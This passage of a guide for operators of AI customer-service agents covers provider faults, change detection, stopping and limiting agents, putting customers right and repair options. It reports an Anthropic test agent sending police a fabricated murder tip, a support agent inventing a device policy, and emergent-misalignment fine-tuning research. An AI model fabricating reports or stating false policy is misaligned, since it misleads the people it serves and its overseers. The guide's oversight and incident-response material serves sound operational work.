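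Anthropic's percentages count requests to the model, and a refund contact takes about five requests. If each request had been routed independently, about 4% of contacts would have included a misrouted request when the rate was 0.8%, and 58% when it was 16%. If routing had been perfectly sticky, with every request in a contact going to the same server, only 0.8% or 16% of contacts would have been affected, but all five requests in each would have gone to the wrong server.

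### Three product changes at Anthropic, March to April 2026

The next spring's problems came from the software around the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces them to three changes that affected a kit for building agents, an assistant for office work, and Claude Code. The changes did not affect customers whose own software called the models directly.

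On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results but much faster replies. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

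On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a cost-saving measure for sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug also made requests more expensive to process, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

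The bug had passed several code reviews and automated tests, and it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude less wordy, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The engineers removed the instruction on 20 April.

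Anthropic says the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions, so testing it alone might not have shown its full effect. The company does not give the size of the evaluation or the results of its other evaluations, so part of the 3% may be due to chance.

The three changes started on different dates and affected different groups of users, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its evaluations. It now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get, and to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's instructions.

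### What carries over to customer service

Both accounts come from a provider describing its own failures, and most of the complaints concerned general use and programming. Neither gives an error rate comparable to the retailer's, so they can't show how often a customer-service operator should expect such faults. But an operator's agents run on the same kinds of servers and software, and changes the operator makes can overlap in the same way. For example, a limit on reply length could easily lead an agent to leave out a condition of the refund policy.

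An operator has some advantages over Anthropic. A refund usually has a correct amount, so a test contact can reveal a fault that an evaluation of general quality would miss. The operator also controls its documents and tools and can restore them. But it can't inspect or repair a rented model's servers.

It may also get less help from its customers. Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find the causes of the 2026 problems because users sent in specific, reproducible examples. Programmers who use Claude Code every day can notice when it gets worse, but someone who contacts a clothes retailer twice a year has little to compare a bad answer with.

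### Noticing a change the provider did not announce

A provider can change a model or its servers without telling the operator. Bajaj gives an early example from March 2023, when developers reported that GPT-4 followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. According to Bajaj, people learned of the change from forum posts about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert went off. Counts of handovers and tool calls may reveal such a change, but they also shift when customers ask for different things.

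Sending the model the same short prompt repeatedly avoids that problem. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next fragments. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages from adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged only very large shifts. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one model this way would cost about $0.14 a year.

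Researchers monitored 189 endpoints (a model as offered by a particular provider) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints had one, and 34 of the changes affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be stable. The researchers contacted four providers, but two said they couldn't share details and two did not reply, so the changes remain unconfirmed. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. It also needs access to the probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway provided.

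*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which two fragments of text are almost exactly tied as the most likely to come next. Even with deliberate randomness switched off, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two answers stops appearing.

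Each check sends five such prompts three times. If the two answers are equally likely and nothing has changed, all three replies to a prompt will match a quarter of the time. They will match for all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. Hourly monitoring would have cost about $0.52 a year for the average endpoint in the study.

The researchers monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, a redirection of requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. The eight changes correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. The endpoints and thresholds differed, so this isn't evidence that changes have become more frequent. The method found no suitable prompts on about a fifth of the endpoints it tried, and it doesn't work if the provider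 hides the start of the model's reasoning.

Neither method shows whether a change matters to customers. When either raises an alarm, the retailer should run its test contacts and compare the results with those from before the change. It should also run these tests regularly when there is no alarm, because a fault may affect long conversations without changing the first word of a reply.

### What pinning a version fixes

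Pinning means requesting one specific version of a model instead of a name that the provider can point to a newer one. OpenAI's "chat-latest" is such a name, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it on 24 June, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Each time, OpenAI recommended other models for production use. An operator that used "chat-latest" for all its agents would have changed them all at once on each of those dates.

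An operator can't always tell from a model's name whether the provider may switch that name to a newer version. In 2025, Anthropic offered short names without dates, which it switched to the newest version, typically within a week of that version's release. For the 4.6 generation and later, Anthropic says that a name without a date refers to one fixed version, whose weights and configuration it does not update. The operator should check the rule for each model it uses.

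Pinning would not have prevented the 2025 server bugs, because they affected how Anthropic's servers ran the models. Pinning the model also doesn't pin the software around it, which caused the problems in 2026, so an operator that builds on a provider's agent kit should pin the kit's version too. Pinning has no effect on the retailer's own documents and tools. The Together AI case shows that even a specific version name may lead to a different model.

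A pinned version also has an end date. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and warns that dates may differ on cloud platforms. In *Clarification needed*, a question on OpenAI's forum, a developer lists four dated GPT-5 versions that OpenAI planned to shut down on 10 December 2026, which for three of them was 16 months after the date in their names. The developer was using one of the four in production and could not tell whether the undated name would continue to work. During the notice period, an operator can run its test contacts on the replacement and then move its agents in stages, keeping some on the old version for comparison.

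## Stopping an agent and putting customers right

Finding the cause of a fault can take days, and agent 17's outdated policy affects another 20 customers each day. The retailer therefore has to limit the damage before it knows what to repair. It also has to find the customers who have already received wrong answers and put things right for them.

### From a lower refund limit to a full stop

An operator can restrict an agent without switching it off. The table shows seven responses applied to agent 17, from mildest to most severe. The outdated policy causes eight wrongly refused refunds, eight wrongly refunded delivery charges and four false statements a day. The agent pays 32 refunds a day, half of them for more than €50.

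| Response | Extra errors it prevents each day | Work for staff each day |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the agent's refund limit from €100 to €50 | 4 of 20 | 16 approvals |
| Require approval for every refund | 8 of 20 | 32 approvals |
| Remove the refund tool | 8 of 20 | 32 refunds to pay |
| Send all refund requests to people | Up to 20 | 50 contacts, or 1 person |
| Roll back the policy document | 20, if the document is the cause | None |
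| Suspend agent 17 | 20 | 500 contacts, or 10 people |
| Suspend the fleet | 20 | 20,000 contacts, or 400 people |

These figures assume that employees follow the current policy and catch every mistake. The three mildest responses restrict only payments, so they mostly protect the retailer, which is losing €40 a day on eight delivery charges of €5 each. They don't help the man with the coat, because an agent that refuses a refund never submits one for approval.

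Sending refund requests to people takes one employee and could prevent all 20 errors, but software has to recognise which requests are about refunds. It could miss a customer who asks how long she has to decide about a dress and never uses the word "refund".

When the retailer suspends an agent, it also has to deal with the conversations in progress. About ten customers are talking to agent 17 at any moment, and it may have promised one of them a refund that it has not yet paid. The retailer can withdraw the agent's payment credentials first, then stop new sessions, and finally pass open sessions to employees along with their records. It should also check the order system for payments that had already started.

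### Automatic limits and who can override them

An agent can go wrong when nobody is watching, so the payment system should hold an agent's refunds once they reach a set number in an hour. A healthy agent at the retailer pays about 40 refunds in a ten-hour day, or four an hour. If refunds arrive independently, it will reach 12 in an hour about once in 1,100 hours. With 40 agents, a limit of 12 would wrongly stop a healthy agent about every three days, while a limit of 15 would do so about every four months. Agents on a returns queue would need a higher limit, as would the whole fleet in January.

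Limits on single agents can miss a shared fault. If a fault doubled every agent's refunds to eight an hour, each agent would have less than a 2% chance of reaching 15 in a given hour. But the fleet's total would rise from 160 an hour to 320, and a fleet-wide limit of 220 an hour would stop the payments after about 41 minutes.

Neither limit would catch agent 17, because its refunds fall. A limit on refunded delivery charges might catch it. Healthy agents each refund about two delivery charges a day. Stopping any agent at its ninth in a day would cause a false stop somewhere in the fleet about once in 105 days. This limit would have a two-in-three chance of stopping agent 17 on the first day, but only if the retailer had already thought to set it. Limits on total refunds are mainly useful against sudden faults, such as an agent that repeats the same payment in a loop.

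The payment system should enforce the limit. Instructing the agent to pay no more than 14 refunds an hour would not work, because each session has no record of what the agent's other sessions have paid. The count should include payments still in progress. Refunds over the limit wait for approval, and the agent should tell the customer this instead of refusing the refund.

More people should have the authority to stop an agent than to restart it. Any employee on duty could suspend one agent, because a mistaken suspension costs at most a day's pay for replacement staff. Only a named manager should be able to raise a limit, after reading a sample of the recent refunds, and the higher limit should expire after a few hours unless the manager renews it. A senior manager should decide whether to suspend the fleet, so the retailer must keep one reachable at all times. The agent should be unable to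 raise its own limit, so that customers can't persuade it to do so.

### Weighing a false stop against delay

Restricting a healthy agent wastes employees' time, while waiting to restrict a faulty one harms more customers. A response is worth its cost if

probability of a fault × daily cost of the errors it prevents > daily cost of the response

Suppose a serious error costs the retailer €30 on average and an employee costs €150 a day. Agent 17's 20 extra errors a day then cost €600. Sending its refund requests to one employee costs €150 a day, so the retailer should do this once it believes that a fault is more than 25% likely. Suspending the agent and replacing it with ten people would cost €1,500 a day, more than the fault costs, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the retailer were certain of the fault.

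If the errors were more serious and cost €300 each, agent 17's extra errors would cost €6,000 a day, and a 25% chance of a fault would justify suspending it. The retailer can't sensibly put a price on some harms, such as an injury from a defective product, and should send contacts about them to people at the first credible sign of a fault in the agent.

A flag from a small graded sample is false about half the time, but it still justifies sending that agent's refund requests to an employee while reviewers grade more contacts. If the flag is false, the retailer loses about €150.

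If a fault affects all 40 agents equally, both costs are 40 times larger. The extra errors cost €24,000 a day, and replacing the fleet with people costs €60,000 a day. The retailer can probably find ten people at short notice, but not 400. It also has less time to check the alarm. Agent 17 makes two extra errors an hour over a ten-hour day, so an engineer can reasonably spend an hour checking, but the whole fleet would make 80 extra errors in that hour. Sending only refund requests to people would take 40 employees and cost €6,000 a day.

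### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost over $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. Its system used no AI, but its staff faced the same choice between stopping the system and looking for the cause. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order settling its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

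Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its customers' share orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a software switch that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The switch activated the new code on the seven updated servers, but on the eighth it activated the old function, which no longer detected when an order was complete and so kept sending more orders. That server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

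Knight had some warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the old function. But nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring tool didn't display account limits, so staff watching it had to know them.

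Knight's engineers searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began running the old function too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The retailer could make the same mistake. If wrong refund answers appeared soon after a change of policy, an engineer might blame the new policy document and return all 40 agents to the old one. Agent 17 would be no better, and the other 39 would start making its errors, raising the total from 20 extra errors a day to 800. Sending refund requests to people would help whether the fault was in the document, the order tool or the model. Until an operator knows the cause, it should therefore prefer limiting what an agent can do to changing its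 components. If it does try a rollback, it can start with one agent and send it test contacts, which takes minutes.

The comparison with Knight has limits. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, so disconnecting the system would almost certainly have been cheaper than leaving it on. But Agent 17 still handles most contacts correctly, so its customers would lose something if it stopped.

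### Replacing an agent with people

Ten people can handle agent 17's 500 daily contacts of twelve minutes each in ten hours, but only if none of them is ever idle. Because customers arrive irregularly, a queue would build up in busy periods and the staff would have no spare time to clear it. A formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published in 1917 gives the chance that a customer waits longer than a time t:

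chance = C × e^(−(n − a) × t / s)

Here n is the number of people working, a is the average number needed (ten), s is the length of a contact, and C is the chance that a customer has to wait. With 11 people, C is about 68%, and 20% of customers wait more than 15 minutes. With 12 people, C is 45%, and about 4% wait that long. The formula assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that each employee handles one customer at a time.

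California enacted Assembly Bill 1609 in September 2026. From 1 January 2027, it will require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give customers in California a simple way to ask for a person during business hours (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). The business must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. Once the customer is connected, the business must try to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. The time limit for connecting does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

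Only public prosecutors can enforce the law directly, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Consumers may still be able to sue over a violation under the state's unfair competition law, according to the National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*. Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handover to a person into their AI service products (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). These products put the customer in a queue, which the operator still has to staff.

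The statute excuses a business that can't comply because of unforeseen circumstances beyond its reasonable control, or because of an emergency such as an IT outage. It is uncertain whether this covers an operator that has switched off its own agents. A failure at the model's provider would seem a fairly strong excuse, stronger than an outdated document that the operator loaded.

A retailer is unlikely to keep 400 people in reserve, so it needs other ways to handle a shared fault. It can send refund requests to people and leave simpler questions, such as where a parcel is, with the agents. If the fault came from a new version of a component, the previous version already serves 5% of customers and could take over the rest. A model from another provider could take over during a server failure if the retailer has already tested its instructions and tools with that model. Employees also need a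 copy of the current policy kept outside the agents' document store.

In a survey by the communications company Sinch, 35% of respondents said that an agent failure had increased the workload of human staff, according to IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem*.

### How often companies withdraw an agent

The figure of 74% for companies that had withdrawn an agent comes from the same survey, which Sinch commissioned. The survey covered 2,527 senior decision-makers at large companies in ten countries in January and February (Sinch, 2026). The 74% refers only to companies that had already deployed an agent (Sinch, *Production is where the real story starts*, 2026). Among those that described their safeguards as fully mature, the figure was 81%.

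The most common reason for withdrawing an agent was the exposure of customers' data, at 31%, followed by false statements or risk to the brand, at 21%. Another 17% cited an inability to audit the agent. Sinch's text describes these percentages as shares of the companies that had withdrawn an agent, but in its chart they add up to 100% only if the companies that had not withdrawn one are included. Data exposure therefore apparently accounts for about 41% of withdrawals.

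Sinch attributes the higher figure for companies with mature safeguards to better monitoring, which lets them see failures that others miss. This is plausible, since an operator that never grades its agents' refunds has no reason to withdraw agent 17. The figure could also mean that the safeguards don't prevent failures. The survey results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations or rule out others. Some companies may have built their safeguards after withdrawing an agent, and others may have safeguards so strict that they stop agents that are working properly. Sinch also reports that financial companies with more mature safeguards were further along in deployment, and a company with more agents has more chances to withdraw one.

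Sinch sells communications infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in naming satisfaction with that infrastructure as the strongest predictor of success. Sinch also asked only whether a withdrawal had ever happened, so its survey is weak evidence of how severe companies' responses were.

According to IT Brew, Gartner predicted that by 2027, 40% of companies would "demote or decommission" autonomous agents because of governance failures. Gartner attributed this largely to companies applying the same rules to every agent, which leaves some too restricted and others not restricted enough.

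### Finding every affected customer

Once the retailer has stopped the errors, it has to find the customers they affected. Complaints would identify very few of them. In ten days, agent 17's outdated policy leads to 80 wrongly refused refunds, 80 wrongly refunded delivery charges and 40 false statements. If one in ten of the 120 customers who were refused a refund or told something false complains, and nobody complains about being wrongly refunded a €5 delivery charge, the retailer hears from 12 of the 200.

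Searching the traces by policy version can identify the rest. If every refund request led to a policy search, this will return about 500 of agent 17's contacts. Software can then recalculate each refund under the current terms to find the wrong payments and refusals. The 40 false statements are harder to find because a person or a judge has to read the replies. If the operator deletes full texts after 30 days, it should suspend deletion as soon as it suspects a fault.

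The search should begin at the first use of the old document, not at the alarm. It should also cover later linked contacts, in case an employee repeated the agent's answer.

Some customers may have made a request that the agent never acted on. A legal analysis on Mondaq gives the example of someone who tells a bank's chatbot "I dispute this transaction" and gets a polite reply, but the disputes department never receives the message. American banks must follow set procedures once they receive proper notice of a mistaken electronic payment. Whether a chat message counts as notice depends on the rule, the channel and the bank's own procedures. An operator is safer treating the date of the customer's first message as the date of the request.

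### What to correct, pay and honour

Different errors need different corrections. If the retailer finds out on day 35 that agent 17 wrongly refused the man with the coat, it should still accept the coat, because he would have returned it in time if he had been told the right answer. Some of the 80 customers who were refused will have given their clothes away or paid to have them altered, and an employee will have to settle those cases individually.

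The woman with the dress needs a correct statement and enough time to act on it. Telling her on day 29 that she has 30 days would be accurate but not much help. The retailer could instead restart the 30 days on the day she receives the correction.

The 80 wrongly refunded delivery charges add up to €400. Asking for the money back would probably cost more than that in staff time alone, and the customers had good reason to believe it was theirs. The retailer should let them keep it. For larger amounts it would need legal advice, since the right to recover a mistaken payment varies between countries and may depend on what the customer did because they believed the money was theirs.

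Corrections can also introduce new errors. An employee may already have refunded some of the 80 refused customers after a complaint, and a program working from the original traces would refund those customers again. The program should therefore read the current state of each order first. A hurried remedy can do more damage than the fault, as at Knight, so the retailer should run the correction on ten orders, check the results by hand, and only then run it on the rest.

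### Air Canada, Cursor and BMW Toronto

Whether an operator must honour a wrong answer depends on the law where it trades, and few courts have considered the question for AI agents. The best-known ruling is Moffatt v. Air Canada. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy required him to request it before travelling.

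In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The tribunal rejected two defences: that the chatbot was separately responsible for what it told customers, and that the correct policy was on another page of the website. It saw no reason why Moffatt, the customer, should have trusted that page more than the chatbot.

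The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and binds no other court, though one may find its reasoning persuasive. PYMNTS overstates it by describing it as establishing that companies are liable for what their AI systems tell customers. Moffatt won because he had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result, so the ruling doesn't make every wrong answer binding on the company. If the woman with the dress returns it the same afternoon, she has lost nothing because of the wrong deadline, and a similar claim would probably fail.

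In April 2025, Cursor's support agent falsely told a developer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. The claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, corrected it on Reddit. The case never reached a court, so it settles no legal question. Searching traces would have identified the developer but not the people who read about the supposed policy elsewhere, so a false statement that has become public has to be corrected publicly.

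In the 2026 BMW Toronto case, the error began with a person. Zack Giacomelli asked the car dealer whether it would buy back his BMW X3. An AI agent called Quinn offered him $27,162.79, exactly what he owed on his car loan. A sales representative then withdrew the offer and told him the real offer was $20,000. The dealer agreed to honour the original amount after the Canadian broadcaster CBC contacted it, according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*.

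The sales manager said that Quinn treated the loan balance as the dealer's offer because an employee had miscommunicated. Quinn was supposed to pass on offers that people had made, not to negotiate. The dealer has since reserved such offers for employees, in effect sending one topic to people. No court ruled on the offer, and the dealer may have given in because of the publicity. Still, an investigation should include what employees entered into the system, since an agent can accurately repeat a person's mistake.

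On 9 March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The guidance states that a business is responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers. The guidance is not legally binding (RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026), but the consumer law behind it is. According to Shadow AI Watch, the guidance also calls for quick action when agents break the rules, particularly if they deal with many people or with vulnerable people.

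### When to tell customers

A notice should explain what the agent got wrong, what the correct terms are, what the retailer has already done and what the customer still needs to do. The man with the coat shouldn't have to work out from a general apology that he can now return it. The notice should also give him a way to reach an employee. If a fifth of the 200 customers reply, one person could handle the 40 contacts in less than a day.

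The retailer should stop the errors before it sends the notices, or a customer who asks agent 17 about a notice may get the old policy again. It can send them before the permanent repair is finished, as long as people are handling refund requests in the meantime.

An incident at Anthropic in 2026 shows how long an error can go unnoticed when the recipient has no reason to complain. On 18 July, an agent in an automated test sent Philadelphia's police a fabricated tip about a murder through a public website. Spam filters caught it, so no investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days later, and stopped the test. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and they called the delay unacceptable. The agent wasn't serving customers, but the police were in much the same position as a customer who doesn't know that an answer was wrong, so only the operator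 could find the error, by checking its own records.

If agent 17's fault lasted 72 days, it would affect 1,440 customers, and under a 30-day retention rule the retailer would already have deleted most of the full conversations from the first six weeks. Taking another nine days to send the notice would use up almost a third of a 30-day return period. The retailer can shorten this delay by drafting a notice in advance and deciding who can approve it. If a fault exposes personal data, the retailer may also face a legal deadline. The GDPR generally gives a company 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anybody at risk.

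## Repairing an agent and returning it to service

If an employee misreads the refund policy, her manager can explain it, and she will probably apply it correctly from then on. Explaining the policy to agent 17 corrects its behavior only in that session. To change what the agent does for every customer, the operator has to change one of its components.

### Matching the repair to the fault

The times in this table are rough and leave out testing.

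| Fault | Repair | What changes | Time | What else it may disturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The store holds last year's refund policy | Replace the document | What the policy search returns | Minutes | Other agents that search the store |
| The instructions omit a condition | Rewrite the instruction | The text sent with every model call | Minutes | Any behaviour, because the model reads all its instructions together |
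| The agent can pay refunds it should leave to staff | Narrow the permission | Which tool calls the payment system accepts | Minutes | Legitimate refunds, which now wait for staff |
| The agent sometimes skips a required check | Move the rule into ordinary code | Which steps run without the model | Days or weeks | Exceptions that the code doesn't cover |
| A note wrongly lists a customer as a business buyer | Clear the stored memory | That customer's later contacts | Minutes | Correct notes, if the operator clears them too |
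| A new model version follows instructions less strictly | Change the model version | Every reply | Hours | Everything the agent does |
| A bad habit persists despite clear instructions | Train the model further | The model's weights | Weeks | Skills missing from the training examples |

The operator should generally start with the repair that affects the least and is easiest to undo. Facts that change, such as refund terms, belong in documents. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends keeping such facts outside the model, where the operator can correct or delete them without retraining.

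Because rewriting an instruction is quick, engineers may do it even when the fault lies elsewhere. Suppose an engineer leaves the old policy in agent 17's store and adds the line "the return period is 30 days" to its instructions. The agent then has two conflicting return periods and may apply either. It will also go on refunding delivery charges, because the new line covers only the return period.

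*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 57,780 development records from 30 popular open-source agents. About 45% of the records concerned the software around the model, and the flaws were spread across its tools, memory, permissions, logging and other parts. The researchers also built a system that repairs this software automatically. It raised success rates on four benchmarks by 6.3 to 18.4 percentage points when it could edit everything around the model, compared with 0.7 to 7.3 points when it could edit only the prompts.

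### Moving required steps into code

An agent can stop following an instruction during a long session. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked how long agents followed written corrections they were given before 173 reruns of failed tasks. Agents followed the corrections in 99% of runs at the start, 71% by the fifth tool call and about half by the 13th. Compliance held up better in short retail tasks, so the problem may be smaller for a refund that takes only a few steps. If a step must happen every time, ordinary software can run it without depending on the model following an instruction.

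Salesforce, which sells the agent-building platform Agentforce, has moved in this direction. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of its AI business, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that models follow complicated processes less consistently than simple ones, and that in finance or healthcare "90% consistency is not okay". His example was the recruitment firm Adecco, whose agents talk freely with job candidates but have to follow a fixed process to assess them.

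In Salesforce's system, a script marks where the software calls the model, and ordinary code runs the other steps. An executive quoted in *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* compares these fixed steps to database triggers, which run automatically before or after every change to a record.

Vivint, a home-security company, used Agentforce agents to send satisfaction surveys after customer-service calls. According to the blog post *The Control Layers of AI*, the agents skipped some of the surveys at random, and nobody noticed for weeks. Salesforce added more fixed steps around the agents. Salesforce also reports that Datasite, which runs a platform for company mergers, added fixed workflows to its agent's plain-language instructions. The share of cases closed without a person then rose from the low 60s to an average of 82%.

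These cases show that operators are making this change, but they are weak evidence that it reduces errors. Salesforce sells the product, and neither account gives error rates from before and after the change. A case closed without a person's involvement may also have ended in a wrong refusal.

For agent 17, code could look up the delivery date, calculate the refund and pay it, while the model works out what the customer wants and writes the reply. An outdated document could then not change the amount, but the agent might still tell the woman with the dress that she has 14 days. The code would contain its own copy of the refund terms. If all 40 agents used that code and nobody updated it when the terms changed, they would all pay the wrong amounts.

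### Why further training is seldom the first repair

Strictly, "retraining" means changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, though people often use the word for any of these repairs. Operators usually retrain a model by fine-tuning it, which is a short period of further training on selected examples.

Agent 17 doesn't need training, because its model correctly applied the policy it found. Training the model to answer "30 days" while the search still returned a 14-day policy could teach it to ignore the documents it retrieves, which would make the next policy change harder to introduce. Training also takes many correct examples, and an operator that rents a model can train it only if the provider allows it.

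The most practical concern is that a repair may damage the agent's other work. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on simulated retail contacts and tested them on retail and three other kinds of service. One method used successful runs, and the other added a second model's comments on whether each action was valid. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in a single run.

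| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before training | 7.2 | 32.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| Trained on successful runs | 27.6 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 30.0 |
| Trained with comments | 26.1 | 19.0 | 26.4 | 33.8 |
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 14.1 | 13.5 | 31.9 | 32.5 |
| Trained on successful runs | 27.6 | 14.0 | 29.2 | 37.5 |
| Trained with comments | 30.0 | 9.5 | 30.6 | 37.5 |

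Retail scores improved in every case, but the smaller model lost between 13 and 19 points on airline tasks. The telecom and telehealth results are mixed and come from only 18 and 20 tasks, so a five-point difference is about one task. If the retailer trained a model on refund contacts, it would need to test address changes and injury complaints too.

Fine-tuning a model on one task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, and it began giving violent and hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, comparing a version of each trained on insecure code with a version trained on secure code. Only two, both with over 200 billion parameters,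 became clearly worse in both of two training runs. Three others did so in one run.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by contrast, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. Differences in training material may partly explain the disagreement, because Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which medical and security examples had stronger effects than code. Customer service is closer to bad advice than to code, since past contacts that include agent 17's mistakes contain wrong advice. But wrong refund terms are much less harmful than wrong medical advice, so the effect may well be weaker or absent. Still, the retailer should remove wrong answers before using past contacts for training.

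Clean examples don't remove the risk entirely. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a finding that fine-tuning on harmless data increased harmful responses by 6.5% in one class of models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that some of the damage may be ordinary forgetting of earlier training.

Training for less time seems to help. In the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein's open models became misaligned, the last copy saved before the misalignment appeared had learned 93% of the task on average. An operator can therefore save copies during training and keep an early one that passes its tests. Schreiber and Goldstein could not save such copies of GPT-4o, but making each training step much smaller removed about three-quarters of its misalignment and kept almost all of its task performance.

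Further training is reasonable when a fault persists despite the right documents and clear instructions, code can't express the rule, and the operator has plenty of checked examples. A model that often misreads the informal language of one market might qualify, as might a small model that the retailer runs on its own servers and that has never handled returns well. If an earlier round of training caused the fault, restoring the previous weights is simpler than training again.

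### Can models repair agents?

Models can already help with repairs, although the evidence comes from simulations. Zhao and colleagues let an agent running on Qwen3.7-max retry 123 simulated service tasks it had failed, up to three times each. The table shows the share of these tasks it eventually completed.

| What the agent received | Retail (26 tasks) | Airline (14) | Banking (83) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
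| Nothing | 88% | 57% | 27% | 43% |
| The test's verdict on the failed run | 85% | 64% | 20% | 39% |
| Its own written reflection on the failure | 88% | 71% | 27% | 45% |
| Another system's diagnosis | 92% | 79% | 47% | 60% |
| That diagnosis, with reminders during the run | 96% | 79% | 59% | 69% |

The agent's own reflection barely helped. The outside diagnosis helped much more, particularly in banking. It came from a model of a different family, working with software that picked out unusual steps in the trace.

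This method repairs one run at a time and leaves the agent unchanged, so the next customer with the same request could encounter the same error. It also requires knowing which runs failed. A benchmark provides that information, but the retailer would have to grade its customer contacts first.

Chen and colleagues' system makes lasting changes. Its language models compare failed traces with the agent's software, group failures that seem to have the same cause, and write a patch. The system accepts the patch only if it reduces the fault in separate tasks without breaking too many that worked before. On tasks the system had not used, success rates rose by 5.9 to 18.4 percentage points with five models. Accepting patches without that check reduced the final scores by 2.0 to 6.1 points.

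The system identified the right step in 85% of 80 human-labelled failures, compared with 55% when it was given the raw traces. The benchmarks covered research questions, programming, everyday apps and command-line work, but not customer service. An operator could reasonably have a model draft a repair, as long as that model doesn't control the tests or the decision to release.

### Correcting agent 17

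Before changing anything, an engineer reproduces the error. The trace of the shoe refund contains the customer's message, the order details and version 6 of the policy. The engineer reruns the contact in a copy of the order system, ten times with version 6 and ten times with the current policy. If the agent pays €85 nearly every time with version 6 and €80 nearly every time with the current policy, version 6 caused the error.

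As with any replay, one run of each would not be enough. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the unchanged retail agent completed 23 of its 26 failed tasks within three retries. An engineer who had made a useless repair before those retries might have thought it worked.

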